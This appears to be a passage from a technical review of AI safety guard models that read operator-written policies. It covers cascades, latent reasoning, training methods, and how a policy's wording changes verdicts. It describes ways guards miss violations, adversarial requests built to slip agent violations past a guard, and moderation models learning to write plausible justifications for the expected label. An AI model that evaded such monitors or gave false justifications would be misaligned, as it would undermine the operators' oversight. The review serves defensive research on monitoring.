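The platform uses 1 unit of compute for each of the million messages plus 100 units for each of the 50,900 sent to the reasoning guard, or about 6.1 million units. Running the reasoning guard on every message would take 100 million. The platform therefore uses 94% less compute but misses 45 more violations a day.

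Lowering the first stage's threshold can recover most of that recall. The classifier might then, for example, catch 99% of the violations but wrongly flag 10% of the compliant messages.

| Set-up | Messages the reasoning guard checks | Recall | False alarms | Cost (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning guard only | 1,000,000 | 90.0% | 19,980 | 100 million |
| Cascade, higher threshold | 50,900 | 85.5% | 999 | 6.1 million |
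| Cascade, lower threshold | 100,890 | 89.1% | 1,998 | 11.1 million |

No improvement to the first stage can raise the recall above 90%, because the reasoning guard makes the final decision. The cascades also produce far fewer false alarms, since both models have to misjudge a compliant message to cause one. The real reduction would be smaller than in the table, because the compliant messages that the first stage passes on are the ones that look most like violations, and the reasoning guard will probably misjudge those more than 2% of the time.

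These numbers are invented, but recall in this range is realistic. OpenAI reported 84% recall on one test set for the monitor in ChatGPT Agent, which uses Safety Reasoner as one of its safeguards. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary that discusses the figure, cautions that sophisticated users may evade the safeguards more successfully.

A cascade can also undo the main advantage of a policy-reading guard, which is that it can apply a new rule immediately. Suppose the platform bans film spoilers, but the first stage is a fixed filter that was never trained to detect them. If the filter forwards only 5% of spoilers to the reasoning guard, the same rate as for harmless messages, and the guard catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% of all spoilers. The operator would see mostly correct verdicts on the spoilers that reached the guard, and might not notice that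 most never reached it.

OpenAI's design partly avoids this problem because its first stage detects topics. A classifier that flags everything about biology can stay the same while the company rewrites its rules on biology, but it won't detect a new topic. Another option is a first stage that also reads the policy, such as PolicyLM. A small model that overlooks an exception in the policy will send some compliant messages to the reasoning guard, which wastes money but doesn't by itself produce a wrong verdict. Overlooking an addition to the policy is worse because the violations never reach the reasoning guard.

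In the guide they announced in October 2026, Ponak and colleagues ask operators to compare models on accuracy under their own policy, cost at their scale, speed, and how easily they can steer the model when the policy changes. They also discuss thresholds, when to send a case to a larger model, and when a single model is the better choice. A single model may be better for a queue of user-reported posts. If half of the posts break the rules, a first stage can filter out few of them without missing violations.

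*Adaptive Model Selection for Efficient and Accurate Safety Guardrails* (Lee et al., 2025) proposes SafeRoute, a system with a small guard, a large guard and a router. The router learns to recognise the cases on which the large guard is likely to do better, and sends only those to it. A cascade that passes on only suspicious messages misses any violation that its first stage classifies as harmless, but a router can send such a violation to the large guard if it recognises the case as hard. However, the router learns from examples, and a case that was easy under the old policy may be hard under a new one.

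### Ten steps of reasoning without words

Li and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed for reasoning. Their guard, LPG, is based on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. It infers the user's intent, finds the rules that might apply, and then gives a verdict. In a complicated case, a version that writes everything out needs hundreds of tokens for the first two steps. LPG replaces them with ten latent tokens, four for the user's intent and six for the policy.

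A latent token is a list of numbers that takes the place of a written word. When a language model writes normally, it turns its internal state into a choice of one token and then reads that token as its next input. LPG skips the choice. A small additional network, Proj, converts the internal state *h* at step *t* directly into the next input *e*:

*e*ₜ₊₁ = Proj(*h*ₜ)

After ten latent tokens, the model writes a short verdict in ordinary text, such as "unsafe, policy 3". Each latent token still requires a full run of the model, so the time increases with the number of tokens, but ten runs are much faster than several hundred.

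The difficulty is getting the ten tokens to contain something useful. Li and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, write reasoning for each training case after showing it the correct answer. They then trained LPG with four objectives:

- LPG should give the right verdict and name the right rules.
- Its internal state just before the verdict should resemble the state of a model that has read the full written reasoning. A weaker version of this objective applies at the end of each latent stage.
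- The latent tokens should contain enough information for the model to reconstruct a short summary of the user's intent and the relevant rules.
- The model should keep its ability to reason in writing.

Among the objectives that shape the latent reasoning, matching the internal state before the verdict mattered most. Without it, accuracy on one benchmark fell by almost 20 points.

Li and colleagues measured what the latent tokens contribute by varying the number of tokens and comparing the results with those of a version that reasons in writing. They used a modified version of DynaBench in which they shuffled the rules and, in some cases, removed the violated rule. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of correct verdicts out of the benchmark's 543 conversations.

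| Deliberation before the verdict | Accuracy | Correct verdicts | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 370 | not reported |
| 10 latent tokens | 72.2% | 392 | 0.87 seconds |
| A larger number of latent tokens | 73.5% | 399 | 1.34 seconds |
| Written reasoning | 73.1% | 397 | about 4.2 seconds |

Comparing LPG with a version that does not deliberate gives better evidence about the value of reasoning than comparing two companies' models, because both versions learned from the same training data. Written reasoning gave 27 more correct verdicts than no deliberation, and ten latent tokens gave 22 more in about a fifth of the time written reasoning took. These differences are fairly small for a test of this size, and they suggest that most of the guard's accuracy on these policies does not depend on deliberation.

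LPG averaged 84.5% accuracy and 77.9% F1 over two benchmarks, at 0.75 seconds per case. That is about 11 times faster than the thinking version of Qwen3-4B, but three times slower than the standard version. Most of LPG's lead comes from GuardSet-X, where it reached 96.9%, compared with 81.7% for DynaGuard-8B, the best of the other guards. LPG had trained on 7,491 other examples from that dataset. On the modified DynaBench, the gap was only 0.4 points, or two conversations.

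Li and colleagues also tested LPG on PolicyGuardBench, a set of web-agent records that it was not trained on. It scored an F1 of 77.9%, which they attribute to its reasoning directly over the supplied rules. But GuardReasoner-8B, which they class as a guard with a fixed taxonomy, scored 77.6%, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 87.8%. LPG's result is therefore weak evidence that it reads new policies well.

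An operator who uses LPG can no longer read the reasoning. For each violation, the guard names the rule, which helps to sort complaints and find rules that cause many false alarms, but it doesn't show which fact or definition made the rule apply. If a forum bans repeated contact after someone has asked for it to stop, "unsafe, policy 3" doesn't show whether the guard detected the request to stop or only reacted to a rude message. A "safe" verdict names no rule, so it doesn't help the operator find out why the guard missed a violation. Without the reasoning, it is harder to improve the policy by the method OpenAI proposed in 2023, which relies on asking the model for its reasons.

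*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes LR-Guard, another team's attempt to restore the explanation. LR-Guard uses latent tokens for a case that the content is safe, a case that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. Unlike LPG, it processes all of them in one pass, which saves more time. A separate component turns the latent tokens into readable text only when someone wants to inspect a verdict, which avoids the computation needed to explain every one. The text is generated after the verdict and doesn't affect it, so a convincing explanation doesn't prove that the guard reasoned that way.

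### Newer guards and the choice of when to reason

OpenAI does not seem to have released a successor to gpt-oss-safeguard. In March 2026, it published ready-made policies for the model in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*. ROOST still listed gpt-oss-safeguard among its community's models in August, when it added Shieldstral, Mistral's 3-billion-parameter classifier for text and images.

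Other companies have released smaller guards that make written reasoning optional. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* accepts an operator's own guidelines, and a marker at the end of the prompt turns its reasoning on or off. IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1, with 8 billion parameters, has a similar switch. Artificial Analysis tested both guards in both modes, along with gpt-oss-safeguard. For gpt-oss-safeguard, it wrote one broad safety policy, including an instruction never to obey commands inside the content, and used it unchanged on the benchmark's three datasets. These cover general harms such as weapons and hate speech, so the benchmark doesn't test whether reasoning helps a guard apply an unusual rule. Artificial Analysis says future benchmarks should test policies supplied at runtime.

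On general harms, written reasoning may add very little. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compares two versions of the same base model, one trained with the GuardReasoner recipe to write a chain of thought before its verdict and the other trained to give the verdict directly. The direct version was just as accurate. When the researchers had a reasoning guard write a new chain of thought for the same case, the verdict almost never changed, which suggests that the verdict was fixed before the model began to write. It could also mean that the case was easy and any sound argument would lead to the same answer. The researchers leave open whether reasoning is unnecessary for moderation or current benchmarks are too easy for it to help.

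The evidence for reasoning is somewhat better on custom policies, which are a harder test. Reasoning gave LPG's written version a five-point advantage on the modified DynaBench. Li and colleagues also found that the thinking version of Qwen3-4B followed policy changes more often than the standard version.

Some developers train a guard on reasoning but don't have it reason when it is in use. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learns from written explanations but outputs only labels. It outperformed several 8-billion-parameter guards. Its performance got worse when its developers trained it on full chains of thought for every case and then switched the reasoning off. Using reasoning selectively in training avoided this problem.

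*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) presents Arbiter, an 8-billion-parameter guard that still writes out its reasoning. To make that reasoning less one-sided, Arbiter considers both the hypothesis that the content is safe and the hypothesis that it is unsafe. It was trained on reasoning it generated itself, so its developers did not need a larger model as a teacher. They acknowledge that the improvement has to be large enough to justify the extra tokens.

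Feng and colleagues instead trained AdaGuard to decide, for each rule in the policy, whether to write out its reasoning or answer directly. During training, the share of rules that a version based on Google's Gemma4-E4B reasoned about peaked at 56% and settled at roughly half. For a version based on NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-4B, the share peaked at 76% and settled at about 43%. On a test set with custom policies, AdaGuard reached an F1 of 88.2% with 4 billion parameters, just behind the 88.8% of Gemma-4-26B, a much larger general-purpose model. Choosing rule by rule could save a lot of time on long policies, where most rules have nothing to do with the content. The risk is that the guard answers directly when a familiar-looking rule contains an unusual exception.

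*RePolicy 4B*, the guard that Jiang and colleagues built for AI agents, reduces the amount of policy text the model has to read. The prompt contains only the titles of the policies, and the guard requests the full text of those that seem relevant before it judges the agent's actions. It therefore has to recognise from the title that a policy applies. In the example that comes with the model, an agent reads a database password from a file and emails it to an outside address, and one of the available policies is titled "External Messaging Safety and Authorization". If an operator puts a rule about passwords under a vague title like "General Conduct", the guard may never retrieve it, even if it could have applied the rule correctly.

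## Training a guard to depend on the supplied policy

Whether a guard uses its policy depends largely on its training examples. Suppose a developer trains a guard on 1,000 labelled cases, each with a written policy, and the correct label matches ordinary ideas of harm in 980 of them. A guard that ignores the policy and relies on its safety prior labels 98% of the cases correctly. Only the other 20 cases train it to use the policy.

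*SingGuard* (2026), an Ant Group paper about a guard for text and images, explains that guards often learn a shortcut, linking surface patterns in the content to fixed labels, so putting a new policy in the prompt may not change the verdict. If every case appears twice, under two policies that give it opposite labels, a model that ignores the policy can get only half the cases right.

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) show how large the problem can be. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, on different data and tested it on two benchmarks. WildGuard covers familiar harms, and DynaBench covers rules that an operator might write for a business. Every training example came with a policy. For the safety data, they turned existing labels into simple rules, such as a ban on printing harmful content.

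| Training data | WildGuard: F1 | DynaBench: F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.0% | 26.7% |
| Safety data only | 79.6% | 33.3% |
| DynaBench data only | 68.0% | 75.4% |
| Half of each, with more examples | 74.5% | 71.8% |

Training on safety data nearly doubled the score on familiar harms but added less than seven points on the business rules. Including a policy in every training example was clearly not enough to make the model depend on it. The model trained on DynaBench data, which contains no list of harms, also improved a lot on WildGuard. Some of its lead on DynaBench must come from familiarity with the format, because the training and test conversations follow a similar pattern.

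### Rules that common sense cannot predict

DynaBench's training data avoids the shortcut by using rules that a safety prior doesn't cover. Hoover and colleagues, from the University of Maryland and Capital One, wrote about 500 rules by hand and used language models to expand them to 5,000. One rule forbids discounts, another allows returns only for orders from the last 60 days, and a third requires the chatbot to call Sales if a customer's budget is over $90,000. The researchers combined and paraphrased the rules to make 40,000 policies, and language models wrote conversations that follow or break them.

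GPT-4o labeled each conversation by checking it against one rule at a time. The guard has to learn the harder task of checking a conversation against the whole policy for any violation. The researchers wrote the policies for the 543 test cases separately, and no rule appears in both the training and the test data.

The resulting guard, DynaGuard, comes in three sizes, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. It was trained on 40,000 DynaBench examples and 40,000 safety examples, a third of them with written reasoning, and then with reinforcement learning on 11,000 examples. An operator can turn the reasoning on or off. This makes almost no difference on DynaBench, where the 8-billion-parameter model has an F1 of 73.1% with reasoning and 72.5% without.

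Hoover and colleagues also tried DynaGuard on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. DynaGuard received the instructions as its policy and explained any violation to another model, Ministral-8B, which then tried again. Ministral's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%, while feedback from three other guards produced no improvement. This is fairly good evidence that DynaGuard can use rules that look quite different from its training data.

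Zhang and colleagues object that DynaBench tests instruction-following more than safety, because many of its rules, like the ban on emojis, concern the form of an answer. Such rules are useful for checking whether a guard reads its policy at all, since nobody could guess the right verdict without them. They are less useful for checking whether a guard can apply a safety rule that contradicts its prior, because an emoji ban contains no definition of harm to interpret and no exception for content that looks dangerous. DynaBench does include some cases that contradict a guard's prior, such as a medical policy that permits anatomical terms, but they are only one of 16 types of difficulty in the test set.

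Language models wrote each conversation in the training data to fit a particular policy, so the same conversation does not systematically appear under a second policy with the opposite label. A guard can therefore learn what a violating conversation tends to look like, such as one in which a user pressures the chatbot and the chatbot gives in. This may partly explain Li and colleagues' finding that DynaGuard often keeps its "unsafe" verdict after the violated rule is removed.

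### Opposite labels for the same content

Zentropi built its first CoPE model to close this gap. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) calls the training method contradictory example training. Each training example consists of a policy, a text and a label. The same text appears under many policies, and its label depends on the policy. For example, one hate speech policy might forbid even subtle slights against a long list of groups, while another forbids only violent threats against a few. A post containing a subtle slight against a listed group would violate the first policy but not the second.

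The researchers started with one moderately strict policy for each of seven areas, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales. They wrote four variations of each, from very permissive to very strict. In some areas, they then made three to five small edits to each version, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups, which turned each original policy into about 15 to 25.

Small edits to the policy discourage another shortcut. If the policies differed only in strictness, a model could estimate how severe a post is and how strict the policy sounds, then flag the post if it seems too severe for that policy. It would get many verdicts right without applying any definition. Removing a single group barely changes the overall strictness, so only a model that checks the list can get the new label right.

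The method also needs clear policies. When a rule only bans "offensive" posts, a model can guess the label from common ideas of offence. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested for clarity with a procedure they call binocular labelling:

1. They wrote a policy, and Claude 3 Opus rewrote it in different words with the same meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool based on GPT-4, labelled the same texts under both versions.
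3. The team reviewed the texts that received different labels and clarified the policy.
4. They repeated the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels exceeded 0.9.

Comparing the labels produced under two wordings of the policy removed the need to label most of the data by hand. But agreement shows only that SafetyKit reads the two wordings consistently. If GPT-4 misreads a rule the same way both times, the affected texts never reach a human reviewer, and the wrong labels become part of the training data.

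The finished model, CoPE-A-9B, is a fine-tuned version of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. It outputs a single token, 0 or 1, without reasoning. The researchers tested it on texts and policy variations they had kept out of training. They compared it with GPT-4o and with two guards trained on fixed categories, where those categories covered the area being tested.

| Test | CoPE-A-9B: F1 | GPT-4o: F1 | ShieldGemma-9B: F1 | Llama Guard 3: F1 |
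|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (internal) | 91% | 87% | 80% | 74% |
| Hate speech (Ethos, external) | 84% | 84% | 82% | 83% |
| Sexual content (internal) | 89% | 82% | 85% | 60% |
| Self-harm (internal) | 88% | 88% | 78% | 73% |
| Harassment (internal) | 73% | 30% | 52% | not reported |

CoPE's advantage is clearest on the internal tests, where the policies are variations on the ones it trained with. On Ethos, a public dataset with its own guidelines, all four models score within two points of each other. Chakrabarti and colleagues take CoPE's score there as evidence that it generalises to new policies. The other two guards' scores weaken that argument because they show that a model can do about as well on Ethos with a fixed definition of hate speech.

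*SingGuard* refines a similar approach. It edits a rule by widening it, adding an exemption or changing the evidence it requires, and then works out the label again. Some edits reverse the label and others leave it unchanged. Without edits that leave the label unchanged, a guard might learn to treat content as safe whenever the policy contains an exemption, even an irrelevant one. *SingGuard* also invents rules outside its taxonomy and presents policies in different forms, such as full text, summaries or titles alone. On a test with changing rules, the guard reached 74.2% accuracy, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model of the same size.

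Feng and colleagues extended the idea to agents. Their training set for AdaGuard has 10,939 examples, with policies of 1 to 100 rules, and uses three kinds of variation:

- **Policy counterfactuals** keep the record of the agent's behaviour and change a permission, condition, threshold or exception.
- **Behavioural counterfactuals** keep the policy and change what happened, for example whether the agent carried out a request or refused it.
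- **Structural changes** shuffle the rules, give them new identifiers or add relevant rules that the agent did not break.

The first two kinds correspond to the rows and columns of the bank example, so the guard has to combine the policy with the facts of the case. The structural changes teach it to ignore differences that don't matter, as shuffling the category numbers did for Llama Guard.

### Rewarding the right rules

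With a yes-or-no label, a guard gets full credit for detecting a violation even if it cites the wrong rule. Feng and colleagues therefore added a reinforcement learning stage that scores the list of rules in the verdict. AdaGuard writes an overall analysis of the case, then lists the identifiers of the violated rules in the order they appear in the policy.

The reward uses two measures of overlap between the guard's list *P* and the correct list *G*. The first ignores order:

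*F*_set = 2 × (number of rules in both lists) ÷ (length of *P* + length of *G*)

The second, *F*_seq, replaces the number of shared rules with the length of the longest sequence of rules that appears in the same order in both lists. The reward *R* is then:

- *R* = −1 if the response is malformed, for example because it names a rule that isn't in the policy
- *R* = 1 if the list is exactly right
- *R* = 0.8 + 0.15 × *F*_seq if the rules are right but in the wrong order
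- *R* = −0.5 + *F*_set + 0.25 × *F*_seq in all other cases

Suppose an agent has violated rules 2 and 5. If the guard answers "2, 7", it correctly identifies one of the two violated rules, so both measures are 2 × 1 ÷ (2 + 2) = 0.5, and the reward is −0.5 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.125.

| Answer | *F*_set | *F*_seq | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 2, 5, 7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
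| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2, 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| No violation | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

A reward based only on the yes-or-no verdict would give the first six answers the same score. These figures leave out a penalty of up to 0.05 for long responses that are not exactly right.

For each case, the model writes eight responses, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The analysis is usually much longer than the verdict and could dominate training, so Feng and colleagues fixed the weights at one third for the analysis and two thirds for the verdict.

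The reward requires the guard to write an analysis but does not depend on whether the analysis is correct. The guard learns from reference explanations in an earlier, supervised stage, but the reward does not penalize it if its explanations later become inaccurate.

### How well the training transfers

Feng and colleagues tested AdaGuard on their own AdaptiveSafety cases and on DynaBench. A guard that always answered "compliant" would be right 50% of the time on AdaptiveSafety and 50.8% on DynaBench.

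| Model | AdaptiveSafety: accuracy | DynaBench: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| AdaGuard-0.6B | 82.6% | 51.4% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 58.9% | 51.9% |

AdaGuard-8B scores almost 13 points lower on DynaBench than on its own developers' benchmark, although GPT-5.2 scores higher on DynaBench. DynaGuard-8B scores 16 points lower on AdaGuard's benchmark than on DynaBench. Each guard does better on the data its own developers made, which suggests that part of what it learned is specific to that data, such as how the rules are usually phrased or how the labellers treated borderline cases.

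Training on counterfactuals evidently doesn't guarantee a general ability to apply policies, at least in small models. The clearest example is the smallest AdaGuard, which scored 82.6% on a test full of policy and behavioural variations but barely better than chance on DynaBench.

Feng and colleagues trained the larger model, AdaGuard-8B, from Qwen3Guard-8B, which flags almost nothing on DynaBench. Their training raised the score there by 25 points, so the model did learn something that carries over. They don't claim that this shows transfer to entirely new kinds of policy.

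They also ran no component ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, so it is unclear how much the counterfactuals, the structural changes or the reward contributed. A rough comparison of the model before and after reinforcement learning suggests that the reward added little. At 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 1.1 points on AdaptiveSafety and 2.0 on DynaBench. At 4 billion, it fell slightly on both. The two sets of measurements used differently prepared inputs, so even these small changes are uncertain.

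### What happens without the paired comparison

In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran an ablation of this kind for images. They trained a guard on images that one policy permits and another forbids. For example, a policy for medical education might allow a nude image that a family platform blocks. To get reliable labels, they had three models describe what each image contains and took the majority answer. A program then applied the policy to that description, so an image's label could change only if a rule changed.

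Training had two stages. The guard first learned from ordinary examples with the order and names of the rules shuffled. It then learned from pairs with the same image and opposite labels. In the second stage, Song and colleagues added a pair loss, a penalty that compares the guard's two scores:

*L*_pair = max(0, *m* − (*s*_block − *s*_pass))

Here *s*_block is the score for "unsafe" under the policy that forbids the image, *s*_pass is the score under the policy that permits it, and *m* is the required gap between them. If *m* is 1, *s*_block is 2.0 and *s*_pass is 1.8, the penalty is 0.8. If a guard gives an image the same score under both policies, the penalty is *m*.

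| Training | 3-billion model: average F1 | 7-billion model: average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 65.8% | 72.9% |
| Both stages, without the pair loss | 56.1% | 59.2% |
| Both stages, with the pair loss | 66.7% | 76.9% |

Without the pair loss, the second stage made both guards considerably worse, even though they saw the same images with opposite labels. This is evidence against the idea that contradictory examples are enough to make a model read its policy. It may be because ordinary training scores each example separately, so the model can drift towards the same answer for both halves of a pair. CoPE did well without a pair loss, but it learned from text and a different mix of policies, so the result may not apply to it.

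The finished guard also did worse on new policies. The 7-billion-parameter version scored an F1 of 86.8% on the kinds of policy it had trained with and 67.0% on policy definitions it had not seen. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, scored 74.2% on the new ones. PolicyShiftGuard still scored higher than Gemini at getting both halves of a pair right on the new policies, 70.4% to 55.9%.

### Labels from running the action

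Language models label most of this training data, and they can make mistakes that the guard then learns. For agents, running the action can provide better evidence. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated business systems with working databases and tools. It creates rules by filling in templates, so a rule such as "each transfer must not exceed $500" comes with a short program that compares the amount with the limit. An AI agent that hasn't seen the policy receives a request and proposes a tool call. The system runs the call, records the result and resets.

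An action can succeed and still break the policy, so a language model judges each call using both the policy and the execution record. The researchers discard any case that the program can't decide. The guard receives only the information that would be available before the action. Every violation in the test data uses a tool that the policy permits, so the guard can't rely on memorising forbidden tools and has to check the amount, the record or the circumstances.

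In each round of training, a second model writes requests designed to get violations past the guard, and the guard trains on equal numbers of violating and compliant calls, including ones it misjudged. Shang and colleagues at Amazon ran ten rounds with a 14-billion-parameter guard based on Qwen3. They measured how many attacks led to at least one forbidden action and how many harmless tasks the system wrongly blocked or refused.

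| Set-up | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent receives the policy, no guard | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Untrained guard, same prompt | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Trained guard | 8.2% | 7.5% |

The trained guard stopped more attacks than the untrained one but blocked twice as many harmless tasks. It may also have learned less about reading policies than these results suggest. The guard can respond at five levels, and only the highest blocks an action. The untrained guard already responded to 96.7% of violating calls at one of the three highest levels, and training raised this to 96.8%. Training mainly made the guard block calls it would previously have flagged with a milder response.

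Results were similar in groups of simulated systems that the guard had not trained on, where 7.9% of attacks succeeded. But those systems used the same ten families of rules, so the test is stronger evidence that the guard can handle new tools and data than that it can handle new kinds of policy.

### When only the label earns a reward

Rewards can also weaken the reasoning that is supposed to connect the policy to the verdict. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied this at Meta on three real moderation tasks in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. They first rewarded a model for the correct final label, much as OpenAI did with Safety Reasoner. The model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became little more than the label.

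Shorter explanations contained fewer factual errors, which made the model look more accurate. Liu and colleagues attribute this to shorter explanations making fewer statements that could be wrong. Teaching the model from worked examples before reinforcement learning kept its explanations well organised, but more of them made claims that the policy or the content did not support. The model had learned to write plausible justifications for the expected label.

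They then added rewards for explanations of a suitable length and for reasoning that met a list of criteria, such as applying the policy correctly. A language model or human reviewers judged the criteria. On one task, this gave the following results:

| Rewards | Qwen3-8B: F1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Plus length | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Plus length and quality of reasoning | 0.61 | 0.60 |

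The confidence intervals overlap, but both models improved by more than 0.1. For Qwen3-8B, longer explanations alone made no difference, so the benefit seems to come from checking what they contain. AdaGuard's reward lacks this kind of check. The check depends on the judge, though, and a model can learn to write explanations that a particular judge scores highly.

Liu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples could match supervised training on tens of thousands. That would make sense if the model gets the rules from the prompt and needs only a little training to apply them. But the study measured performance on set tasks and did not change the policy to see whether the verdict changed too. The few examples may instead have adjusted behavior the model had already learned.

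### Written rules that the classifier never reads

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, introduced in early 2025, use written rules during training. The rules, called a constitution, describe permitted and forbidden content. For example, they permit recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. A language model uses these descriptions to write many synthetic prompts and answers, and the classifiers learn from them. A deployed classifier does not receive the constitution when it checks a message, so it is a fixed filter.

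To change the rules, Anthropic has to generate new examples and retrain the classifier, which still takes less work than relabelling data by hand.

The shortcut problem largely disappears for a classifier like this. If a company enforces one set of rules everywhere, a model that learned those rules in training can be just as accurate as one that reads them each time. The design is a poor fit for a service whose customers want different rules. For example, a hospital could not make an exception for its toxicologists by adding a sentence to the policy.

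## Writing a policy that a guard can apply

A hospital with a policy-reading guard could write an exception for its toxicologists, but the result would depend on the wording, which might not make clear whether a toxicologist's assistant is covered. The guard may also have no way to tell who is asking. A human reviewer who was unsure could ask a colleague, but a guard has only its input and what it learned in training.

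Palla and colleagues describe how companies usually prepare a policy for human reviewers. Experts draft it, annotators test it on borderline and invented cases, and their feedback shapes the next draft. Reviewers also understand hints and unstated assumptions that a model often misreads. If the company then trains a fixed filter on the reviewers' labels, the large number of examples offsets some individual mistakes. A model that reads the policy in its prompt lacks this protection, so one badly worded sentence can affect every case that sentence covers.

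Reviewers may also follow rules that are not in the written policy. Berlin and Swanda explain in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) that Cisco's definition of harassment was originally in three places: a two-paragraph public description, a workbook of rulings for the review team, and a prompt in the software. The three contradicted each other on questions such as whether criticism of a public figure's work counts as harassment.

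People do not always apply a detailed policy well, either. Berlin and Swanda gave human annotators and language models the same long definitions and 392 conversations to judge. Three annotators disagreed about whether the user intended a non-violent crime in 30.1% of conversations, compared with 8.4% for three models. Some annotators marked a conversation only under a related category, such as financial harm, when it also counted as non-violent crime. The models avoided that mistake because they judged each category separately.

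### How much wording and format matter

Palla and colleagues tested how a policy's wording affects classification, using 2,115 playlist requests from users of a music platform. They worked with the platform's moderators to label the requests and reported results for six labels: harm, self-harm, hate, sexual content, jailbreak and not violating. GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model, received the name and description of each category and had to answer with one of the names.

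The researchers rewrote the descriptions in five ways while trying to keep the meaning. They changed the punctuation, added bullet points and sections, shortened the text, made it wordier, or simplified it for annotators. Over five runs, the version with bullet points and sections had the highest average accuracy and the wordy version had the lowest. Presenting the policy as XML, YAML or JSON instead of plain text also changed accuracy.

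The repunctuated and shortened versions were almost equally accurate, at 78.90% and 78.97%, but they led to different answers on some of the same requests, an effect called predictive multiplicity. An operator who tidies up a policy could therefore start blocking different users without seeing any change in average accuracy. Larger models were less sensitive to wording but still showed the effect. In one comparison, two versions had nearly the same average accuracy, but one was about five points more accurate on hate.

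Some of these differences may come from small changes in meaning. The original hate policy covers requests that "incite violence or hatred", while the wordy version covers those with "the potential to incite or provoke" them. The wordy version is broader, so a guard that follows its policy should flag more requests under it.

A longer policy can work better if the added text is useful detail rather than wordiness. When Palla and colleagues expanded one-line descriptions into full guidelines step by step, average accuracy rose, although some categories benefited more than others.

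*Safety-Flag* (2026) reports a similar test on small general-purpose models from 2024. The models answered with one letter for "flag" and another for "do not flag". One variant of the prompt reworded the policy, and another swapped the two letters. Each cell gives the share of harmless texts the model flagged, then the share of violations it missed.

| Model and test set | Original prompt | Policy reworded | Letters swapped |
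|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 97% / 0% | 49% / 1% | 33% / 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | 21% / 0% | 24% / 0% | 16% / 3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, XSTest | 34% / 0% | 35% / 0% | 14% / 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | 26% / 6% | 30% / 6% | 4% / 46% |

Rewording the policy made little difference to Qwen and Gemma. Llama had a lot of room to improve because it had flagged almost everything under the original prompt. Swapping the answer letters, which have nothing to do with the policy, affected all three models. On the Ethics test set, Gemma went from flagging too much to missing almost half of the violations. Models trained as guards may be less sensitive to the letters, but an operator should test the answer format as well as the rules.

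Software can also add its own answer format to the operator's policy. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a tool that adds an instruction to end the reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". If the policy already requires a 0 or a 1, the model receives conflicting instructions.

### What to put in the policy

Some of the earliest practical advice comes from Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*. They had led safety teams at OpenAI and Facebook, and later founded Zentropi. They wrote for general-purpose models like GPT-4 and based their advice on experience and their own experiments, without publishing measurements. They recommend that policy writers:

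- Use headings, lists and bold type, and put defined terms in bold every time they appear.
- Put common categories first, which often means starting with what is allowed, and move up any category that is especially important to get right.
- Tell the model to work through the sections in order, and explain how each one relates to the last.
- Define key terms once and use them to build more complex definitions.
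- Split broad categories, such as "prohibited speech", into smaller ones, such as threats and slurs.
- List what each category excludes, then what it includes.

Spotify's results support the advice on structure. The advice on order works around a weakness, because the position of a category wouldn't matter to a guard that passed an order test. Telling a guard to reason step by step helps only if it writes out its reasoning, so the instruction is of little use for a single-pass model like PolicyLM.

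Willner and Chakrabarti admit that the resulting documents are tedious to write and maintain. Their own sample policy on hate speech defines "protected class" but later uses "protected category group", which it doesn't define. One of its exclusions also appears in the list of inclusions. A human reader would probably work out the intended meaning, but a guard might not.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) now provide better evidence on how much detail to include. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, they labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and gave general-purpose models up to three parts of Bluesky's policy: 242 words defining the labels, 1,574 words on the principles behind the rules, and 1,198 words of detailed rules and exceptions. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the detailed part came from Hive, the company that supplies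 Bluesky's automated labels.

When given only the label definitions, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and improved F1 by up to 25%. The principles helped less consistently. Only about 27 of the 1,000 randomly chosen posts broke the rules, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

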